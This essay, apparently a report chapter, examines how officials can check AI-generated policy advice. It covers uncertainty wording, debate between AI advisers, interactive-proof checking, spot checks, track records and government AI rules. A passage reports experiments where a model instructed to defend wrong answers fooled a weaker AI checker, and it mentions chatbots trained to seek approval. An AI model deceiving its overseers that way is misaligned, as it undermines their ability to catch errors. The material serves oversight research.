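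The briefing should express uncertainty in both words and numbers. The reason is mainly practical. One reader may take "likely" to mean 60 per cent and another 90, while a bare 92 per cent can look more exact than it is. None of the experiments here compares the two forms directly, and studies of each form separately give mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance. Marusich and colleagues found in earlier experiments that information about uncertainty improved people's decisions. But Palod and colleagues cite a study in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the system but did not make their decisions more accurate.

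Cohen and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason for the mixed results. On the visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who saw a written explanation, although this difference just missed statistical significance. On the logic questions, the probabilities didn't help, and students who saw them got 47 per cent right. The AI had often spread its probabilities over several answers in the puzzles, so students could see the uncertainty, but in the logic questions it had often given a very high probability to a wrong answer. A probability is only worth showing if somebody has checked, before the briefing, how often such figures turn out to be right. The briefing also has to make clear what the number counts, such as simulated futures.

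The briefing should also give the condition that would reverse the advice, such as electric buses costing more than €55 million a year. Such conditions, given as ranges, have improved people's understanding of a model, but nobody seems to have tested whether they stop officials from accepting bad advice. Like the inconsistent explanations studied by Kim and colleagues, a reversal condition may help by giving the reader something definite to doubt. Officials can read it in ten seconds, but finding it can take days if the analysts have to run new simulations.

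Finally, officials should record a judgement before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Other forms use a checklist or a timer, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the officials who most need the method may benefit least from it.

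De Jong describes a 2025 experiment on a related method that he and his colleagues called partial explanations, in which the AI withholds some of its explanation so that people have to reason for themselves. Participants reasoned for themselves when they felt able to solve the problem, but otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This is a problem for trade-off analyses because officials usually cannot work out what a simulation will predict, so asking a minister to guess next year's passenger numbers, for example, would waste her time.

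She can, however, write down how much she would pay to save a tonne of carbon, or which group she would protect first, and later check whether the analysis used the same values. Asking for her favourite plan would be riskier, since she might then defend it even if the evidence shows it is wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' three-step study, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36 per cent when they were most confident.

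An official making a single large decision can easily spare five minutes to write down a view, but a caseworker with 40 files a day would lose more than three hours. Forcing methods are therefore hard to keep up in routine work. De Jong adds that most of the evidence comes from single sessions, and that people may learn to fill in such prompts without thinking, just as they dismiss computer warnings. Officials should probably reserve the method for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo.

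All four additions make the briefing longer, so the adviser has to cut something else. Medical Xpress (2023) reports research by Samantha Kleinberg and colleagues in which most people made worse decisions when they received extra information. The adviser can move the method, the full table of scores and the background to an annex. But leaving things out is also risky. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that people infer things from an explanation that it does not contain. An official who reads about cost and waiting times may assume that somebody also looked at safety. The adviser can prevent this by adding a sentence on what the analysis left out.

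### A half-page brief

The following brief is for an invented decision. A region has six ambulance stations, and a simulation of emergency calls has compared the region's current arrangements with a plan to close two stations at night.

> Before reading on, could you write down your answer to this question? If callers in the towns waited 3 minutes less for an ambulance, how much longer could callers in the northern valleys reasonably wait? The analysis favours closing the two valley stations at night and moving their crews to the towns, where nine in ten night calls come from. The average wait would fall from 11 minutes to 8 in the towns and rise from 16 to 25 in the valleys. Across the region, it would fall from 11.5 minutes to 9.7, at the same cost. However, valley patients already wait longest, and some might not survive a 25-minute wait. The analysis did not estimate deaths. The advice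 treats a minute's wait as equally important everywhere. It reverses if you think a minute matters more than three times as much in the valleys as in the towns, or if the valleys' share of calls rises from 10 per cent to more than 25. The regional average would very likely fall, as it did in 475 of 500 simulated years (95 per cent), but all the simulations used the same model. When a university team checked the model against last winter's calls, the model's average waits were wrong by 1 minute in the towns and 4 in the valleys. Nobody has tested keeping one valley station open, or nights when snow closes the valley road.

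The brief takes one to two minutes to read, plus the time the official spends on the opening question. An official who wrote a number below 9 disagrees with the plan, because valley callers would wait 9 minutes longer. This disagreement is about values, and the averages would have hidden it. The official may still accept all the forecasts. If every minute counts equally, nine callers who each save 3 minutes balance one who waits 27 minutes longer, so a 27-minute increase in the valleys would be justified, though few officials would write down that number.

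The official can also check most of the arithmetic. Ninety per cent of 8 minutes plus 10 per cent of 25 is 9.7 minutes, which matches the brief. The official depends on the university team for the waiting times, which come from the simulation. The team's result deserves attention because the model is least accurate in the valleys, where the plan would do harm. If valley waits rose by 13 minutes instead of 9, the region's average would still fall. But the advice would reverse for anyone who thought a minute in the valleys mattered a little more than twice as much as one in the towns.

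An adviser could slant this brief without writing anything false. Leading with the regional average and moving the valley figures to an annex would make the plan look like a simple improvement. Putting "up to 20 minutes" in the opening question would probably lead the official to write a higher number. A good precaution is to show the draft to someone who opposes the plan, such as a valley doctor, and ask whether they would have made the same case against it. The doctor would probably want to know why nobody had tested keeping one station open, and the official should ask for that test before deciding.

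## Checking advice that nobody can follow in full

An official who reads the ambulance brief can check its arithmetic, but only specialists can assess the simulation that produced the waiting times. If a second team of specialists reported different waiting times, the official would have to decide which team to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can make such a choice without first becoming an expert. Goldman thinks novices can do better than trust experts blindly, though not always by much, whereas the philosopher John Hardwig had argued that blind trust was their only option. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence novices can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

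The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends almost the same list to policy makers, because people who cannot assess a technical claim may still be able to assess whoever makes it. But Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is an AI.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Novices can judge some arguments directly. An official can check the sums in a brief, for example. More often they have to judge from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, she probably knows more. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Such replies from a language model are no sign of expertise, because it writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. An objection that the model leaves unanswered is still informative,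 but someone has to raise it.

Agreement can mislead even when all the experts are human. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a hundred of them agreeing with him adds no evidence that he is right. Suppose an official thinks a plan has a 50 per cent chance of working, and an adviser who endorses 80 per cent of plans that work and 20 per cent of plans that don't endorses this one. The official should now be 80 per cent confident that it will work. A second adviser's endorsement should raise that to 94 per cent if the adviser is equally good and fully independent, but should leave it at 80 if the adviser only copies the first.

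This can happen even if the second adviser isn't a perfect copy of the first. Goldman shows that the second adviser's agreement adds no evidence whenever it is as likely when the first adviser is wrong as when the first is right. Two conversations with the same chatbot come close to this case. Models from different companies are safer, but they have learned from much of the same text.

Goldman considers credentials a kind of agreement too, because a university that awards a degree confirms that the graduate has mastered what its experts consider basic. The nearest equivalents for AI are exam scores and reports by outside evaluators. These are weaker evidence, because a person who passes an engineering exam has usually learned plenty that the exam didn't cover, and a program may not have. The models that Lucau and Voicu tested wrote accurate justifications for routine Romanian bills but unfounded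 ones for unusual bills. An adviser should therefore ask how well a system has done on work similar to the analysis in question.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 5 per cent of reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. An official can find out who sells an AI system as easily as who paid for a study, but knowing the seller's interests won't reveal all of the system's biases. A chatbot's training, for example, may have taught it to seek approval, and nobody can look that up. To detect such a bias, the official needs experiments, such as AlgorithmWatch's test of changing the politician's name.

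Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who knows no astronomy can therefore still find out that an astronomer predicts eclipses correctly. This check works just as well for an AI, which can also answer thousands of old questions in a day.

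### What spot checks find

The most direct way to check a long analysis is to pick some of its steps at random and examine them. A step might be a figure and its source, a conversion from miles to kilometres, or one equation. If 5 per cent of the steps are wrong, each step picked has a 95 per cent chance of being correct. The chance that 45 picked steps are all correct is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 per cent. So 45 checks will find at least one error about 90 per cent of the time, however long the analysis is.

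That makes spot checks a good test for careless work, but they are almost useless for finding a single decisive mistake. Suppose the ambulance simulation has 10,000 steps, and one of them sets the speed on the valley road at 80 kilometres an hour instead of 50. Forty-five random checks would have a 0.45 per cent chance of finding it. A 90 per cent chance would require checking 9,000 steps. Checkers also miss errors. If they notice only four in five, their chance of finding an error in the careless analysis falls from 90 to 84 per cent.

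An adviser can do better by concentrating on the steps that matter most. The analysts can change each input in turn, rerun the simulation and list the inputs that could reverse the advice. If there are 60 of them, including the road speed, a person can check them all in a day or two. Some random checks are still worthwhile, because this method misses errors that matter only in combination and the analysts may leave something off the list. Neither kind of check can find a missing step, so a checker could approve all 10,000 steps without noticing that the analysts never estimated deaths.

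### Two advisers and a lay judge

An opponent who knows the subject may find the one bad step in an analysis much faster than random checks would. This is the idea behind debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than people do. Two AI advisers argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. Each adviser has a reason to point out the other's worst mistake, so the judge only has to assess the steps in dispute. The method works only if defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

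Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser. They randomly pick which answer the adviser argues for, so it is wrong about half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison with 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. They gave a first answer, questioned either two debaters or one adviser over three rounds, then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the debaters and advisers, and could cite sources.

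*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, on ten scientific subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In the two experiments most directly comparable to the COVID-19 study, 92 people each read one debate and 80 each questioned one adviser. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers.

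| Experiment | Format | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | One adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific subjects, 2026 | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific subjects, 2026 | One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the 2026 experiment, debate changed 19 people's answers from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. The single adviser changed 16 for the better and 18 for the worse, yet people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

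The 16-point rise makes the 2026 result look more impressive than it is. The debate group started at 41 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin, so it had more room to improve than the other group. The final scores were only nine points apart, and chance could easily produce that gap between groups this small. The COVID-19 study had better-matched groups and many more judgements, though all came from the same 68 people.

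Both comparisons also overstate the advantage of debate, because the single adviser was wrong half the time, and no government would knowingly rely on such an adviser. The COVID-19 figures allow a rough correction. People with a correct single adviser ended up right in 84 per cent of sessions, and people with a wrong one in 37 per cent. If people reacted in the same way to a better adviser, a single adviser would match debate when it was right about 70 per cent of the time, and beat it when it was right more often. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser is unreliable or nobody knows how reliable it is. In 140 sessions, a wrong single adviser contradicted people who had started with the right answer, and about half of them gave it up.

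Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had seen the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The share of correct group decisions rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room, but the discussion added nothing to what they had concluded alone. A minister who wants to use debate could therefore ask three officials to read one and vote before discussing it.

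Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 per cent. When seven AI judges discussed a debate, panels of mixed models improved from 58 to 64 per cent, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. This is what one would expect from Goldman's example of the guru and his followers.

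In both studies, the two debaters were copies of one model. If that model had no information that snow closes the valley road, neither debater would mention it. The questions also had right answers, so the results don't show whether debate helps people decide how much weight to give a minute's wait in the valleys.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Debate may reinforce this bias, because one side always makes an articulate case for the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected 62 per cent of the wrong answers people held with low confidence, but only 33 per cent of those they held with high confidence. A single adviser corrected 42 per cent of the confident wrong answers, though the difference from debate may be due to chance.

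Officials have a further disadvantage because they normally know what the system recommends before they check it, and they expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Confirmation bias*, giving 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy where the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

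Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the original success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's, which only works while people can answer some questions that the model can't.

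Officials should be better able to judge a system's advice if they do not know which answer it favours. An adviser could have two AI systems argue about closing the valley stations and let the official read the exchange before seeing the recommendation. Unlike a briefing that lists the case for and against, the exchange lets each side answer the other. This does not work if the official already knows the recommendation, for example from the newspapers.

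### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

A persuasive liar can still win a debate. Computer scientists have a stricter method called the interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. The checker chooses questions that give a false claim a known chance of failing, however clever the prover is.

A colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. She has to say whether he swapped them. She will always know if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. A liar would get 20 answers right in a row less than once in a million attempts, so the man can become almost certain that the colours differ without seeing the difference himself.

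Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this method to a fallible person questioning a language model. They call the aim "verifiability without transparency", because the person never looks inside the model. In their example, a model claims that its conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if a check fails and accepts it if enough checks succeed.

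The proof assumes a known minimum chance, c, that the person carries out each check correctly. If a false claim would pass a correct check with a chance of at most q, then its chance of passing the check as a fallible person carries it out is at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

With 100 requirements and one clash, a random check misses the clash 99 per cent of the time, so q is 0.99. If the organiser gets nine checks in ten right, the formula gives the chance that a bad schedule passes a single check as 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 99.1 per cent. She would need 332 successful random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and reduce that chance to 1 per cent, provided she was as reliable the second time.

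Random checks are more useful when each one tests a large part of the work. Multiplying two large tables of numbers is tedious, but a short random test catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with rates of human error they chose themselves. In their example, someone who does the full multiplication may accept a wrong product up to 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for someone who does five of the short tests.

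These guarantees depend on c, which is hard to establish. It is a minimum that has to hold for every check, even when the checker is tired or the model presents its answer confusingly, so an average from a group of volunteers is not enough. Nobody has yet tested the method on people. Each extra check also adds another chance of rejecting a good plan by mistake. The guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim. If each review lets through one bad plan in 20, and a model submits 20 bad versions in turn, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent.

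A second AI could do the checking if it is good enough. Zhang and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, question a larger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the formal rules. When they told the larger model to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, it fooled the smaller one in 6 per cent of 198 attempts, and in 9 per cent when they also told it that the checker was a smaller model. In ordinary runs on a harder exam, the smaller model approved 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right.

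### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics provides an example of perfect checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines, which is far too long for anyone to check by reading. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

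Nobody has to follow every step of a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the checking program applies fixed rules to every line. It can therefore catch a single bad step among millions of good ones, which spot checks could miss. People still need to trust the program, and to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure they express what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

A computer can check parts of a policy analysis just as strictly. It can confirm that the weighted scores add up, that no other plan on the list dominates the recommended one, and that the plan stays within every legal limit. For some kinds of optimisation, the optimisation program can also show that no better plan exists under the same equations by supplying a certificate that a separate program can verify quickly.

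But a mathematical proof starts from axioms its readers already accept, whereas the ambulance analysis starts from claims about how fast ambulances travel on a valley road in January and how many people will call. Logic cannot settle those claims, or whether a minute's wait matters three times as much in the valleys as in the towns. Even if a machine-checked proof showed that closing the stations was best under the analysts' assumptions, the valley doctor could accept every line and still reject the plan. Zhang and colleagues similarly exclude contested judgements from their guarantees because there is no agreed truth to check them against. Machine checking would still help, because the official could stop worrying about the arithmetic and spend the time on the assumptions.

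### Trust that builds up over time

Governments can also learn how far to trust a system by comparing its results with other people's and with what later happens. The quickest way is to have a separate team repeat the analysis, whether or not a law requires an audit. By Goldman's reasoning, the second result adds evidence only if that team could have avoided the first team's mistakes. The second team should therefore start from the question and the raw data, use a different model, and write down its answer before seeing the first team's.

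Having two teams check the advice helps less when they share sources of error. If each team is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and half of each team's errors come from a shared source, such as faulty records of emergency calls, both will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for independent teams. Disagreement between the teams can be more useful than agreement. If one team expects valley patients to wait 25 minutes and the other expects 33, someone might trace the difference to the road speeds each team assumed, then measure the actual speeds.

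A government can also run a system alongside its existing practice for a while without acting on the results. In the ambulance region, dispatchers could work as usual while the simulation predicted each night's waiting times, and managers could compare the predictions with the actual times every morning. After 90 nights, they would know whether the model's four-minute error in the valleys was due to chance. But both valley stations would be open during the trial, so managers could not learn from it how long patients would wait if the stations were closed.

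Forecasts are easier to score if the system gives them as probabilities and somebody records them in advance. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues scored their participants' confidence this way. The score was 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than always saying 50 per cent, and 0.335 after a single adviser, considerably worse.

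Track records are least helpful for rare decisions. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least nine of its first ten decisions right, so ten decisions are too few to distinguish it from one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Over 100 decisions, the first system's chance of getting at least 90 right is less than 1 per cent. An ambulance service can collect 100 nightly forecasts in just over three months, but the 2007 rules for the Colorado River lasted almost 20 years.

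Human experts have the same difficulty. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) summarises a classic study by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts' intuition is sound when their subject has regular patterns and they have had long practice with feedback. Emergency calls probably meet both conditions, but a new tariff or a river-sharing agreement meets neither, whether the advice comes from an economist or an AI.

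Analysts can get faster feedback by scoring the smaller forecasts that a large decision depends on. The case for electric buses depends partly on their battery range in cold weather, which the city can measure in the first January. If that forecast is badly wrong, the city has a reason to reconsider, although an accurate forecast would not confirm the ones for later years. Analysts can also test a system on past decisions, but a language model may have learned from its training data how those decisions turned out. When a supplier replaces the model, the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

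Acting in stages may be the best substitute for a track record when a decision comes once in a generation. The ambulance region could close one valley station at night for three months, keep its crew on call nearby, and compare the waiting times with both teams' forecasts before deciding about the other. The trial would also answer the valley doctor's question about keeping one station open.

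## Rules and institutions that stand behind the analysis

The ambulance region could run that trial, but probably no general rule on government AI would require it to. Most such rules cover decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a visa or stop a benefit. Closing two stations at night would affect thousands of possible callers, but it isn't a decision about any particular person.

### Which rules reach advice on policy

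The main American rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. The strictest duties in this memorandum, known by its number, M-25-21, apply to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action with legal or other significant consequences for people's rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets.

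An agency must test high-impact AI before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to document all this, and told them to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

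The definition isn't limited to decisions about individuals, so it could cover AI that decided where to station federal fire crews. But much policy analysis probably falls outside it. OMB does not count a system as AI if people wrote all its rules, which would exclude most conventional simulations. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes crime forecasts, diagnosis and benefit decisions, but not drafting regulations or comparing policies. An official who used a chatbot can also argue that their own judgement was the principal basis for the decision. The public may then never learn that they used it, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use AI in common commercial software instead of reporting each use.

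The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI. Article 13 requires suppliers to make systems for these uses transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Article 14 requires human overseers who understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and can override the system. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that affect them. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments delaying them took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as education, employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.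 The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates either.

The European list does not include general policy analysis. Another article is more relevant because it requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A ministry can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

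Canada's rule is stricter about decisions on individuals and explicitly excludes policy decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before a covered system goes into production. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system, whether AI or simple rule-based software, that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that only give an officer a summary or a score, even if the officer makes the final decision. For systems that support policy decisions, the guide only recommends that departments consider complying voluntarily.

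Of the frameworks covered here, only Britain's is mainly about policy analysis. In 2012 the government cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line because of errors in its modelling. A review by the Treasury's top official, Nicholas Macpherson, led to a manual on the quality of analysis, now in a new edition as *The AQuA Book*. It gives four people separate roles: a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off. The new edition adds guidance on "black box" models, which people can judge only by their inputs and outputs. But the book is only guidance, and a citizen cannot take a department to court for ignoring it.

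British departments must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. This requirement could cover a model used to inform a major policy choice.

| Framework | Decisions about individuals | Advice on broad policy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if the AI's output is a principal basis | Sometimes, for example where safety is at stake | Safeguards due by April 2026 |
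| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, in the listed fields | Mostly not | From December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Yes, even if an officer decides | No, compliance is voluntary | Systems developed or bought since April 2020 |
| UK transparency records | Yes | Possibly, if the tool's influence is significant | Compulsory for central departments since 2024 |
| UK AQuA Book | Yes, where they rest on analysis | Yes | New edition in 2025 |

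### Reasons a court will accept

American agencies also have a duty that is much older than these rules and certainly covers broad policy. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency that makes a regulation to state the regulation's basis and purpose, and a court can strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the *State Farm* case of 1983, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers cannot defend the rule with new reasons later.

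An agency does not have to explain every step of a model to meet this duty. Judges have upheld many rules based on complicated models, and they usually defer to agencies on technical questions. But they expect an agency to disclose the model's assumptions and defend its method when someone challenges it. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' working hours because the agency had given the public no chance to comment on the method behind its crash-risk model and had not explained critical parts of that method.

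A partial explanation can therefore satisfy the law if it covers the data, the main assumptions, the method and the serious objections. Saying only that the program ranked an option first would not be enough. If the ambulance plan were a federal regulation, the agency would have to publish the road speeds it assumed and respond to the valley doctor.

The duty works less well when a language model writes the text, because a chatbot can easily produce a preamble that contains everything a judge looks for. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In her abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Dooling argues that this presumption was perhaps acceptable while agencies could be assumed to control the writing of their own rules, but that contractors had already weakened that assumption and AI has destroyed it.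 She accepts that AI can legitimately help with a rule, but calls policy decisions "human terrain".

Oddly, an agency may therefore have more trouble defending an honest simulation it cannot fully explain than fluent reasons that nobody there held. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel similarly warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions, and he argues for holding agencies accountable for outcomes instead.

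Courts can reject a false reason if they find out about it. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because evidence, largely from the department's internal documents, showed that it was contrived. The equivalent evidence for an AI analysis would be the prompts and drafts, which may not survive. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI material is more likely to count as a federal record if an agency relied on it in a decision. But agencies may destroy records that are only "intermediary" once they have created the next document.

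Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Challengers will probably do best by finding mistakes in the published text, such as an invented source, an unsupported figure or an important comment that the agency did not answer. The Department of Transportation, which planned to draft rules with a chatbot, has lost many lawyers who might have caught such mistakes. An agency can protect itself by having the responsible official write down the reasons for a rule before a model drafts anything, so that there is a record that the reasons came first.

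### Ben Green's case against human review

Many of these rules rely on a person to check the machine. Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful".

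Green argues that all three approaches require something people mostly cannot do. People defer to bad advice from algorithms, as research on automation bias shows, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Neither giving explanations nor telling people to be careful reliably helps. If he is right, a rule that requires human review protects people much less than it appears to.

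His second argument is that such a rule does active harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool and answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of whoever chose or sold the tool. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, in sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret. The court required that judges receive written warnings about the score and not treat it as decisive, but it did not require evidence that the warnings would help them use it better.

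The argument is strongest when a reviewer has to notice an error the system gives no sign of, such as a good plan missing from a shortlist.

### Surveillance towers and address lists

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs American immigration enforcement, has provided a test of Green's argument. OMB appears to have anticipated his criticism in M-25-21, where it wrote that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, tells agencies to ask what a hiring decision was actually based on. The AI was generally not a principal basis if an official really reviewed the underlying documents and decided from them, but it was if officials simply ratified its output, even though a human formally approved every result.

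Emily Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, says DHS does not apply the test this way. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), she describes border surveillance towers that scan camera images, pick out objects that may be people and alert agents. DHS decided that the towers were not high-impact, reasoning that the AI merely alerts agents when it detects something it has been trained to recognise.

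Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. This is persuasive, because an agent who arrives and finds a cow can correct a false alert, but no one will correct the tower's failure to send a real one. She goes further and argues that people cannot review an AI's output independently, because seeing it influences them. That seems too strong. The Dutch civil servants who had to choose a teacher for dismissal had a readable assessment to compare with the algorithm's score, and they mostly overrode the score.

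A second tool, ELITE, is a harder case. DHS first presumed it was high-impact, then decided it was not. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that, according to the department, ELITE extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check each lead before acting. An officer can compare an address with the warrant it came from, so real review is at least possible. The public would need to know whether officers do this and how often they find mistakes.

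DHS gives the high-impact label to Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints, although Froude also writes as if the department had kept all its immigration enforcement tools out of that category. The public has learned little from the label. EconoTimes notes that the entry on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights contains only the statement that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", without any results.

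A new DHS directive on AI, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes a critic who points out that a waiver needs no independent review and never expires. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, which for the safeguards in M-25-21 requires a written justification, a yearly renewal, a report to OMB and normally a public summary. The criticism therefore matters most for rules that exist only in the directive, which may include parts of its ban on improper mass surveillance.

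The DHS cases support Green's second argument better than his first. The department uses human review as a reason to avoid stricter safeguards, even though the rule it is acting under was meant to prevent this. But the cases don't show that its officers are bad reviewers, because nobody has published a measurement of how well they review.

### Replies, and proof in advance

Defenders of human review can say that a poor check is better than none. A reviewer who catches one serious error in five still prevents some harm, as long as having a reviewer does not make everyone else less careful. Defenders can also point out that much of Green's evidence comes from quick judgements about individuals, such as defendants awaiting trial. A minister choosing a river plan has months to decide, staff to help, and several hostile state governments looking for mistakes in the plan.

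Another objection is that Green holds algorithms to a standard that existing practice rarely meets. Judges were allowed to set bail unaided without anyone first having to prove that they did it well. A department may rely on a senior official's hunch instead of a simulation if only the simulation requires evidence beforehand.

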